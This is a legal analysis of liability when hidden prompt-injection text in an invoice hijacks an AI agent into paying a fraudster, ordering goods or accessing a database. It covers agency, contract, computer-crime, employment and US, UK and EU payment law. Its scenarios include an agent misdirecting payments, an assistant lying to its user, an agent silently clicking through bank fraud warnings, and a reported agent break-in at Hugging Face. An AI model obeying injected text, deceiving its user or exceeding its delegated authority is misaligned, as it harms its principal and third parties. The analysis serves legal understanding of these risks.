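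Under the control argument, taken to its limit, the user is responsible for anything a stranger can get the agent to do, including things she could not have seen. Under the purpose argument, taken equally far, any outside influence would cancel her consent. An agent that pays bills has to act on text that outsiders wrote, so nobody could then safely accept an order or a payment from an agent.

### What a clerk can do in the owner's name

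Agency law has dealt with similar disputes between people for centuries. In that law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for somebody else, the "principal", so a human clerk is a better first example than software.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, the clerk has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes that his employer wants it done and the belief rests on something the employer said or did. If he has orders to pay a supplier and reasonably believes a forged letter that gives new bank details in the supplier's name, he pays with actual authority despite his mistake. He may be just as blameless if he pays a stranger because of a letter forged in his employer's name, but he then has no actual authority, because his belief rests on nothing the employer said or did.

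Hidden text in an invoice may present the new account number as a fact about the supplier, or it may pose as an order from the user. An investigator who has recovered the wording can see which it was. The user has a stronger argument that she did not consent if the text posed as her order.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that somebody may act for the principal. If a firm has let its clerk order from a shop for six months and has paid every bill, the shop has good reason to believe that the clerk's next order is authorized. The fraudster can't rely on apparent authority, because he knows that the firm never agreed to pay him.

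If the clerk goes beyond both kinds of authority, the employer doesn't have to honour the deal unless she ratifies it, which means accepting it afterwards while knowing the important facts. In variant A, the agent tells the owner that it has paid her supplier, and she says nothing for a month. Her silence doesn't ratify the payment, because she doesn't know that the money went to a stranger. If the agent had instead ordered goods without permission, and she kept them after finding out, she would probably have ratified the order.

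The clerk may also have to compensate his employer if he ignored her limits, or the outsider if he claimed authority he didn't have.

These rules fit software badly. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, since a program is not a legal person. A program owes nobody a duty and has no money, so the owner, the outsider or the companies behind the software bear a loss that a careless clerk might have shared. The test for actual authority also depends on what the clerk reasonably believed, and a court can't examine a program's beliefs in the same way. The court could instead ask what a competent human assistant, given the same instructions and documents, would have thought the owner wanted. This suggested test would preserve the distinction between the two forged letters, but it isn't established law.

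Treating the agent purely as a tool also leaves a court with no obvious way to separate the payments the owner wanted from the one the fraudster arranged, because a tool can't exceed its authority. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case about a shopping agent, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for such agents.

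### An order the owner never wanted

The invoice payment was supposed to settle a debt the firm owed, so a different example shows the contract rules better. Suppose the hidden text makes the agent order £700 of printer cartridges from an honest online shop and send them to the fraudster's address. The shop delivers them and wants to be paid.

In the United States, the main statute on such orders is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that state legislatures can adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of UETA confirms that two programs can make a contract. Under Maine's version, in the Legislature's *Automated transaction*, this holds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The owner therefore can't escape the contract merely by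 showing that she never saw the order.

She could argue instead that the order was not hers. Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security check worked. The official commentary describes an electronic agent as its user's tool and counts its acts as the user's. The shop would say that the order came from her agent through her login. She would reply that a stranger had controlled the agent, which made the order like a forged signature. Section 9 gives her some support, because a successful login shows whose agent placed the order but not whose wishes it followed. The shop still seems to have the stronger argument, because UETA was meant to let businesses rely on automated orders and this one would have looked normal.

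Section 10 offers some relief for errors, such as when a customer types 100 instead of 10 on a company's website and the site gives her no chance to notice or correct the number. She can cancel if she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and takes no benefit from them. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* limits this relief to an individual's own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, as does New Jersey's version in Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes*. The cartridge fraud is different, because the mistake occurred inside the owner's agent and she never dealt with the shop's website.

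If the agent had only advised her to buy the cartridges and she had ordered them herself, she would have dealt with the shop's program, but the usual basket page and confirmation button would have let her correct the order. Section 10 can also help where the shop and the firm have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. The firm can cancel if it followed the procedure and the shop did not, provided the shop would have caught the bad order by following it.

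Virginia's statute on software and digital information has a separate rule for consumers. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer defenses* defines an electronic error as an error in a message that a consumer creates "using an information processing system", if she had no reasonable way to detect, correct or avoid it. The definition doesn't require the system to belong to the seller, so a consumer might argue that it covers her own assistant, but the rule would not help a firm that buys cartridges.

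Outside these rules, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Courts usually ask what the other side knew, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) Singapore's Court of Appeal applied that question to software. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold coins at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the court found it had no right to. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found that he had not set out to exploit another trader's mistake. The honest shop is in an even better position, because it charged its normal price.

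The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, gave a more direct answer in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Under this rule, the owner would probably have to pay for £700 of cartridges. If the agent had ordered 900 cartridges for a two-person office, the shop might have had reason to check. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but this one places the risk sensibly because it protects honest sellers without helping fraudsters.

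### The EU's proposal for shopping agents

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on how much consumers let their agents do. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. It is not yet law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force.

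Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, explains the proposal's two articles on agents. Article 26 would cover businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts without human intervention. When a consumer first uses the software, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she has set (such as a price above some limit), or let the agent make contracts without asking. She could change this setting at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the provider would have to confirm her choice on a durable medium, such as an email she can keep. In a dispute, that record could show how much freedom she had given the agent.

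If the consumer has chosen to confirm contracts, the agent must first give her the key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Asking her to approve "the usual order" would probably not be enough. Whatever setting she has chosen, the agent must also disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing the contract, or any other conflict of interest, and then ask for her confirmation. Lawyers at William Fry infer that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Article 27 relaxes the information duties when both sides use automated systems.

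Under the proposal, therefore, an agent that follows a consumer's instructions acts for her. The recitals, which explain how to read the articles, state that she keeps her consumer rights even if she lets the agent act alone. The outcome is less clear if hidden text makes the agent ignore her settings. The 2005 directive leaves the validity of contracts to national law. If the new regulation does the same, a consumer whose agent spent £700 despite a £100 limit would have a good complaint against the agent's provider but might still have to dispute the purchase with the shop.

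Article 26 would not help the owner in the invoice fraud, because it excludes financial services and the proposal protects consumers, whereas she was acting for her firm. Voluntary terms may help businesses instead. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data contracts* lists webinars on 9 and 10 December 2026 about model terms for AI contracting and how to choose a trustworthy system.

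### Deceived about what, or about why

Sometimes a person sincerely says yes only because somebody has lied to her. US contract law distinguishes two kinds of lie, fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement.

Suppose the assistant shows a button marked "preview" that places an order. A user who presses it is deceived about what she is doing, and she has not agreed to buy anything if she neither knew nor had a reasonable opportunity to find out what the button did. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is consistent with this. Under the Ohio text, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, a person can make a contract by doing something that she "knows or has reason to know" will complete the transaction.

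Now suppose the button is marked "buy", and the assistant has falsely told her that her old printer is about to fail. She knows what she is doing, but the assistant has misled her about why she should do it. She has made a contract, but she can cancel it if the lie was serious enough and she was justified in believing it.

The difference matters most when an honest seller is involved. If the user never agreed to the deal, the seller usually has nothing to enforce. If she agreed because of a lie, she can lose her right to cancel once the seller has relied on the deal. A shop that didn't know about the fraudster and has already sent the cartridges can normally keep her payment, so she would have to pursue the fraudster instead.

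A lie about the other party's identity is harder to classify, and the invoice fraud depends on one. The owner knows that she is paying £940 but is wrong about who will receive it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, split three to two over a similar problem in *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003). A fraudster used another man's driving licence to get a car on hire purchase, then sold it to Hudson, an honest buyer. The majority held that the finance company had agreed to deal only with the man named in the written contract, so the fraudster had no right to the car that he could pass on. The minority thought that the company had made a contract with the fraudster in the showroom and could cancel it only until an innocent buyer bought the car.

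The wording of an approval request can also affect what the user consented to. If the screen names the supplier and hides the account number, the owner's approval covers a payment to the supplier and arguably nothing else. If it clearly shows the new number, she has approved a payment to that account because she wrongly believes it belongs to the supplier. She is still a victim of fraud, but an honest outsider has a better claim to rely on her approval.

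### When the agent breaks into a system

The stakes are higher if the hidden text makes the agent commit what looks like a crime. Suppose the agent uses a stolen password to enter another company's customer database and sends the contents to the fraudster. The database's log shows the internet address of the agent's owner, and her laptop shows that she was logged in.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtaining information. Companies can also sue under the act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. In the Perplexity case, Amazon wanted to stop the company's assistant from shopping on its site for users. The assistant runs in a browser on the user's computer, sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what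 to do next. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the user had accessed them, using the assistant as a tool, because the act applies to "whoever" enters a computer and software is not a person.

The judges had to decide whether Perplexity or its users accessed Amazon. Those users had told the assistant to shop there, so although the ruling could alarm a victim of prompt injection because it seems to make her the intruder, the judges had no reason to consider a user whose agent went somewhere she never sent it. They also limited the decision to access under the act and to the assistant's dealings with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". MediaPost's *Appeals Court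 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

Even if a court held that the owner's tool had entered the database and that the access was therefore hers, a prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended it. Her state of mind decides the case:

| State of mind | The owner in this example | Enough for unlawful access under the CFAA? |
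|---|---|---|
| Intent | She tells the agent to get into the database, knowing that she has no permission | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | She believes the agent is probably breaking in and deliberately avoids checking | Arguable: courts can treat this as knowledge, but the offence requires intentional access |
| Recklessness | She knows that the agent sometimes obeys strange emails and leaves it running anyway | No |
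| Carelessness | She never thought about the risk | No |

Another offence in the act does cover reckless damage to a computer, but only by someone who entered it intentionally and without authorisation. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-spreading program that disabled much of the early internet. He had not meant to cause such damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because, unlike the owner of a hijacked agent, he had deliberately released a program to enter computers he had no right to use.

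If the agent only forwards data that somebody else has already stolen, it may not have entered any computer unlawfully. Other offences then become more relevant, but they usually also require a guilty mind. Under US trade-secret law, for example, a person who passes on a company's secret commits a crime only if she intends to benefit someone other than the owner and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed.

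The fraudster is still responsible when somebody else's machine carries out the fraud. Criminal law has long recognised the innocent agent, a person who carries out a crime without knowing it. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a young child gave it to the baby. The court treated the mother as the killer. US federal law similarly holds responsible anyone who wilfully causes another person to do a criminal act.

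This doctrine fits variant C better than variant A. If the assistant persuades the owner to run a command that attacks another company, she is the fraudster's innocent agent, much like the nurse. If the assistant carries out the attack itself, the fraudster has used the owner's tool. Either way, she has a defence because she didn't know what was happening, even if the police never find the fraudster.

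Sometimes nobody has the necessary intent. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick reports a general view that a CFAA prosecution is unlikely over the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, partly because no human decided to break in. He adds that if a person must have done the accessing, it is hard to tell which person.

The owner's position changes once she learns of the attack. If the other company tells her about it on Monday and she leaves the agent connected until Thursday, a prosecutor could argue that she had accepted what it was doing. She may face a civil claim for carelessness even if she committed no crime. A California statute prevents people who used an AI from defending such a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

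### The employee whose account sent the files

An employer that finds a client list missing will often see only that an employee's account sent it. The demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot showed that this can happen without the employee doing anything wrong.

An employee can answer the authority argument more easily than the owner of the firm can. If her employer chose the assistant, connected it to the files and told staff to use it, the claim that the user picked the tool and took the risk applies mainly to the employer. It applies to her if she installed an unapproved assistant and gave it her login. Breaking a software rule may justify discipline, but it doesn't show that she wanted to leak anything.

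The CFAA would probably not decide her case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was paid to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had permission to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, an employee who is allowed to open the client list does not exceed her authorised access by opening it, even if she means to leak it. A deliberate leaker could still face charges under trade-secret law or a claim for breach of contract, and those would depend heavily on what she knew and intended.

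She can lose her job on much weaker grounds. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without proving misconduct. In Great Britain, the usual test for an employee protected against unfair dismissal comes from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978). The employer must honestly believe that she did it, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, but that belief can turn out to be wrong.

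Her best argument is therefore that the investigation was inadequate. If the employer knows that an assistant had access to the files but checks only the account log, she can argue that it ignored the most obvious innocent explanation. The employer should at least look for the assistant's transcript and any message containing an instruction to send the list. A tribunal might be less sympathetic if she had deleted the transcript or never mentioned the assistant when questioned.

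### The three variants

The table applies these tests to the invoice fraud. Its last two rows change the harm but keep the division of work between the owner and her agent. "Settled" means the ordinary rules give a clear answer once a court accepts the facts, and "argument" means good lawyers could disagree.

| Question | A: the agent acts | B: the owner approves | C: the owner acts on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
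| Did the owner authorise the payment, under agency law? | Argument: she allowed supplier payments, but the fraudster chose the account | Argument: she approved a payment, but perhaps not to that account | Settled: she made it herself, so no question of an agent's authority arises |
| Can the fraudster rely on her consent to keep the money? | Settled: no | Settled: no | Settled: no |
| Must she pay an honest shop for an order the fraudster caused? | Argument, and the shop probably wins | Argument: it depends on what the screen showed | Mostly settled: yes, if the shop knew nothing of the lie and has delivered |
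| Has she committed unlawful access under the CFAA if the fraud leads to a break-in? | Settled: no, if she didn't intend it | Settled: no, if she didn't know what she was approving | Settled: no, if she didn't know what her action would do |

In variant A, the owner's best argument is that she gave the agent permission to pay a particular supplier and that the hidden text was disguised as an order from her. Her position would be weaker if she had told the agent to pay whatever account an invoice listed.

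Variant B is the hardest to predict. If she saw only "the usual supplier payment", she can say she never approved a payment to a new account. If the bank's app then showed her the account number and she confirmed it, her opponent will say she had a reasonable opportunity to notice the new account. The experiments on how people review approval requests may help her, but they would not settle the point.

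The owner in variant C has the weakest grounds for denying that the payment was her act, although the assistant lied to her most directly. She typed the number and pressed the button herself, so she can rely only on having been deceived. That is enough against the fraudster, and it protects her from a criminal conviction for something she didn't understand. It protects her much less against an honest company that accepted her order as genuine.

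## Who bears the loss when the assistant pays a fraudster?

By the time the owner learns that her supplier never received the £940, the fraudster has probably emptied the receiving account. She bears the loss unless a bank has to refund her. Whether a bank must do so depends on payment law, which defines "authorised" in its own way. Variant C is her clearest case for a refund in the United Kingdom, but it gives her almost no claim in the United States.

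The main American rules cover only personal accounts, so the American version of the fraud targets a household. A woman lets an agent pay her bills from her personal bank account. A fraudster emails an invoice for $940 in the name of a plumber she has used before, with hidden text that gives the fraudster's bank details. As before, the agent pays in variant A, she approves a payment to "the usual plumber" in B, and she pays on the agent's advice in C.

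### Regulation E's definition

The householder's claim would fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. Together they limit a consumer's losses from an unauthorised transfer. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the official text from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it, that person lacked "actual authority" to do so, and the consumer gained nothing from it.

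The first condition rules out variant C, because the householder initiated the transfer herself. The CFPB's official comments make an exception for someone forced to withdraw money at a cash machine, but not for someone deceived into sending it. The condition probably rules out variant B too, because her click released the payment. If the button said "preview", she could still argue that she didn't initiate a transfer.

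The second condition requires actual authority, so it isn't enough that the order looked genuine to the bank. The third is easy to meet here because the plumber still wants his money. It would be harder to meet if the agent had bought her a washing machine she hadn't asked for and she had kept it.

The most important exclusion from Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer covers transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. If she lends her debit card to a nephew for $50 of groceries and he spends $500, she is liable for all of it, unless she had already told the bank that he could no longer use the card. The exclusion doesn't apply if he got the card from her by robbery or fraud.

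An agent with the householder's login resembles the nephew, except that the nephew is a person.

### Is the agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company, a trust or a government agency. Software is neither, so somebody other than the agent must have initiated the transfer in variant A, and there are three candidates.

The bank would say that the householder initiated the transfer, using the agent as her tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about who had accessed Amazon's computers. On this reading the transfer was not unauthorised, and the bank owes her nothing. But if a consumer initiates everything her software sends, she would also initiate the transfers a criminal makes after taking over her banking app, and the CFPB treats those as unauthorised.

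The bank could instead argue that she gave the access device to the company that runs the agent. A company is legally a person, and if it holds her login and sends the orders from its own servers, it is in much the same position as the nephew. She would then bear the loss. This argument is weaker if the agent runs on her laptop, in a session she opened, and the company only supplies the model.

The householder would say that the fraudster initiated the transfer through her agent. He is a person, he had no authority, and she gave him nothing. She has some support in the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, under which a consumer who is tricked into revealing her login has not "furnished" an access device. A transfer is also unauthorised if a criminal hacks into a company she had shared her account details with and uses them to take her money, or hacks into her phone and pays himself from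 her mobile wallet. The phone example is the closest to prompt injection, because the criminal takes control of something she had set up to make payments and may never learn her password.

The bank can reasonably reply that a mobile wallet has no authority to decide whom to pay, whereas the householder let her agent work that out from her bills. The fraudster sent an email that the agent was supposed to read, and didn't break into anything. The guidance also dates from 2021, before agents of this kind were in use, and it helps banks comply with the law but doesn't bind a court.

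The householder's reading fits the definition's wording best, particularly if the hidden text posed as an order from her. If the text instead presented the new account number as a fact about the plumber, the agent's payment looks more like a mistake made by a nephew she sent on an errand.

### Two views from the industry

Specialists disagree about how clear the law is. Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, wrote in its June 2026 briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that the question of whether a user or her bank bears the loss is "largely settled". In the firm's view, anyone who gives her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows, unless she had told the bank that the third party no longer had permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

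The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, had reached a different view in January. Its white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), followed a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, and found that existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agents. The association accepts that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. But it leaves open whether a consumer who connects an agent has "provided" an access device, and what follows if the agent exceeds its authority or someone compromises it.

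The two are partly discussing different cases. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck her bags. Nobody attacked that agent. If a company runs it with the passenger's login, the rule about the nephew gives Goodwin a good argument. Goodwin does not discuss an outsider who takes control of the agent, and the phrase "human or AI" does not address the definition of a person.

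For variant A, the association's view is better. Its members would benefit if the law clearly put these losses on customers, so its doubts deserve some weight. Other lawyers also seem to think courts will have to decide. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

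### What the bank must prove

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the householder is not liable for the transfer unless the bank can show that she authorised it. According to Goodwin, a transfer is presumed authorised if it was made with credentials the householder gave to an agent, but the bank would first have to prove that she gave them. A record of a successful login doesn't prove that, because a thief with her password would leave the same record.

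The bank must also investigate. According to the CFPB, it must start promptly once she complains, even by telephone, and cannot wait for her to send documents. It must make a reasonable review of its own records. The CFPB found that one institution had broken this rule by rejecting complaints simply because the customers had paid the same merchant before. The householder's bank might make a similar mistake if it saw the plumber's name on her earlier payments and investigated no further. She should still send the agent's transcript, because the bank's own records will not show the hidden text.

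If the transfer was unauthorised, the Consumer Bankers Association's summary puts her maximum loss at $50 when she reports it within two days of discovering it, and $500 when she reports it later but within 60 days. She would recover at least $890 of the $940 payment in the first case and at least $440 in the second.

Her carelessness does not affect these limits. The CFPB gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card, which does not increase her liability. The bank therefore cannot increase her liability by arguing that a careful person would have noticed something odd about the invoice, and has to show that the transfer was authorised.

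### Credit cards and business accounts

A household that pays by credit card comes under Regulation Z instead. The card issuer has the burden of proof, and the customer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. However, a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The card issuer could therefore argue that the householder made the agent look authorised by giving it her card details, an argument that Regulation E doesn't allow.

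Card users can also dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or they don't accept them, and Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears that loss. The card networks have voluntarily waived the customer's liability for unauthorised payments. The Consumer Bankers Association is concerned that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, which may lack these protections.

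The networks have also begun to write rules for agents. Goodwin reports that Visa requires a company that offers agent payments to register, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November conference where speakers discussed the problem behind such rules, that a bank can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A company that follows the network's rules will probably avoid the network's fines, but a customer can still bring a claim against it.

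Businesses have much less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts, and their payment orders fall under state law, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a bank and a business customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came through neither someone it had trusted with payments nor someone who had gained access to its systems. If the two-person firm were American, it would find that hard to prove, because the fraudster worked through its inbox and its agent.

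### New terms at American banks

In October 2026 several large banks restricted AI agents' access to accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions, although customers can share read-only information through certain approved services. Bank of America said it would limit access until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready, because thousands of "rogue agents" might appear.

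In November the banks changed their customer terms. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, says that Citi now treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer and that PNC has restricted transfers and payments by unauthorised agents. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a report for the Korean news site Wikitree, says Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the agent.

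Wells Fargo's changes to its online access agreement took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and that the bank reserves the right to block such tools. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement itself is firmer. An agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", and the bank does not check them, even if an attacker has manipulated the agent by prompt injection. Customers must also keep evidence that they have withdrawn an agent's permission.

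Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who let somebody else use her account had authorised all of that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". But the agreement defined a representative as a person, so it was unclear whether software counted, as it is under Regulation E. The new section removes that doubt as a matter of contract.

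Contract terms can't settle who bears a consumer's loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB treats an attempted waiver as a violation. So if the fraudster initiated the payment in variant A, the bank cannot make it the householder's payment by "deeming" it hers. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's clause is itself subject to the law. The terms could still give the bank evidence. If it requires customers to register their agents, as Wells Fargo says it may, the register will show that the householder chose to give this agent access. A business doesn't have the Act's protection, so the clause could decide its case.

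The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from an account that pays almost nothing into one that pays 3% or more. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits. The fraud risk is still real, but this motive makes a bank's decision to block agents poor evidence of how dangerous agents are.

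### How regulators have responded

Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials believe the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. The officials' belief is hard to reconcile with Goodwin's view that the question is largely settled.

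On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' new terms unfairly made customers responsible for losses. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) named California as one of them.

### Consent under British payment law

Under British law, the two-person firm has two ways to recover its £940. The first is a refund for an unauthorised payment under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. A firm with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover counts as a microenterprise, and its bank can't remove these protections by contract, though it can for a larger business.

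Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. She can consent in advance, but she must do so in the form and by the procedure that she agreed with her bank. In variant A, the bank will say that the standing permission was consent in advance, and the owner will say that she agreed to pay only her suppliers. Arzu Abbasova, whose RUSI commentary is the source of the invoice fraud scenario, makes a similar distinction between permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and a general discretion to choose recipients. The rules do not specify which of these a customer gives when she sets up an agent.

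The owner's difficulty is that the bank has never seen her limits, which are in the agent's settings. It saw only an order that arrived by the agreed procedure.

Under regulation 75, if she denies that she authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no fault in its service affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking login, is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that she authorised the payment, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the bank accuses her of fraud or gross negligence, it must give her supporting evidence.

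Under the rule, a login record is evidence but is not conclusive. The rule was written for stolen cards and passwords, and it fits variant A well because the bank's record would be the same whether the owner or the agent had sent the money. It helps her less if she admits that she connected the agent, because the dispute is then about how far her consent went, which can't be determined from bank records.

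If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day after it learns of the problem. It may deduct up to £35 in some cases. It can refuse any refund if the owner deliberately or through gross negligence failed to keep her security details safe.

She could lose her whole claim under that exception. A British bank usually asks for a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, before it pays a new account, so variant A could happen only if the agent could pass the check or the bank did not require it. If the owner had given the agent her password and access to her codes, the bank would say that she broke her duty on purpose. If she had logged in herself and let the agent work in the open browser, she would have a better answer, because she disclosed nothing. And if the bank skipped a check that the regulations required, she bears none of the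 loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

### Reimbursement when the payer was deceived

The second way to recover the money applies when the payer authorised the payment but was tricked into it, which is known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Until recently, its victims had few rights. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 abroad. The Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a payment that its customer has clearly ordered.

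Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many of these victims. The scheme covers bank transfers made within the United Kingdom by consumers, charities and microenterprises, but not card payments or transfers abroad. The maximum was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. The bank may subtract an excess of up to £100, so the owner would receive between £840 and £940, normally within five business days. She has 13 months to claim. Her bank and the bank that received the money share the cost equally, which gives the fraudster's bank a reason to watch for accounts like his.

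A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it has to prove that her conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness. The customer is expected to pay attention to specific warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree that the bank may tell the police. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to a victim whose vulnerability made her less able to protect herself from the fraud.

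Warnings are likely to matter most in the invoice fraud. Most British banks compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and tell the payer if they differ. In variant C the owner would see that message herself. If the bank told her only that the names did not match, and her assistant had just told her about the supplier's new bank, the bank would struggle to show that she was grossly negligent. Its case would be much stronger if it had warned her that the payment looked like invoice fraud and told her to call the supplier.

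In variant A, only the customer's agent sees the warning. It might click through without telling her, and it is unclear whether that would count as carelessness on her part. The scheme judges how the customer behaved, and she can hardly have ignored a warning nobody showed her. The bank might argue that she chose an agent that ignores warnings.

### Between the two regimes

Abbasova argues that variant A may qualify for neither kind of refund. The first requires that the owner did not authorise the payment, and the bank can cite her standing permission as authorisation. The second requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending the money, and the fraudster in variant A deceived only the software.

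The gap exists if a court reads the rules literally. The owner believes the agent's false report that it has paid her supplier, but by then the money has gone, so the report can't have caused the payment.

She has two good answers. First, the scheme already protects companies and charities, which a fraudster can deceive only through whoever acts for them. Nobody would refuse a company's claim because the fraudster fooled its bookkeeper and not the company itself. Second, the bank should have to treat the agent consistently. To defeat her first claim, the bank says that the agent's order counts as hers, so it should also accept that a trick played on the agent counts as a trick played on her.

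The bank's best reply is that the scheme was designed for people under pressure, whom a warning or a telephone call might stop. If it also covered payments made by software, banks would in effect be insuring products that they did not make, choose or test. The Korea Daily reports that PNC's chief executive has made a similar complaint in the United States and wants AI developers to bear responsibility for such accidents. Whether the owner can recover her loss from the agent's provider is a separate question from whether her bank must refund her.

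The owner should probably win under one regime or the other, because it would be strange if someone deceived less directly had less protection, but the point is untested. She could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for small firms and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so she may not have to wait for a court to interpret the scheme.

### The position in the European Union

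The British regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which still applies through each member state's law. The two therefore have almost the same rules on consent and on what a recorded payment proves. The main difference is that the directive gives a deceived payer no general right to reimbursement. In variants B and C, a European owner would usually have to rely on national law or her bank's goodwill.

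Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number, and a bank that fails to do so can be liable for the loss. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would require a bank to refund a consumer tricked by somebody posing as that bank. The fraudster in the invoice case poses as a supplier, so this refund right would not apply.

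### The same payment in two countries

The table shows how these rules apply to the firm's £940 and the householder's $940, assuming both victims are honest and report the fraud promptly.

| Variant | UK firm: unauthorised payment | UK firm: APP reimbursement | US household: Regulation E |
|---|---|---|---|
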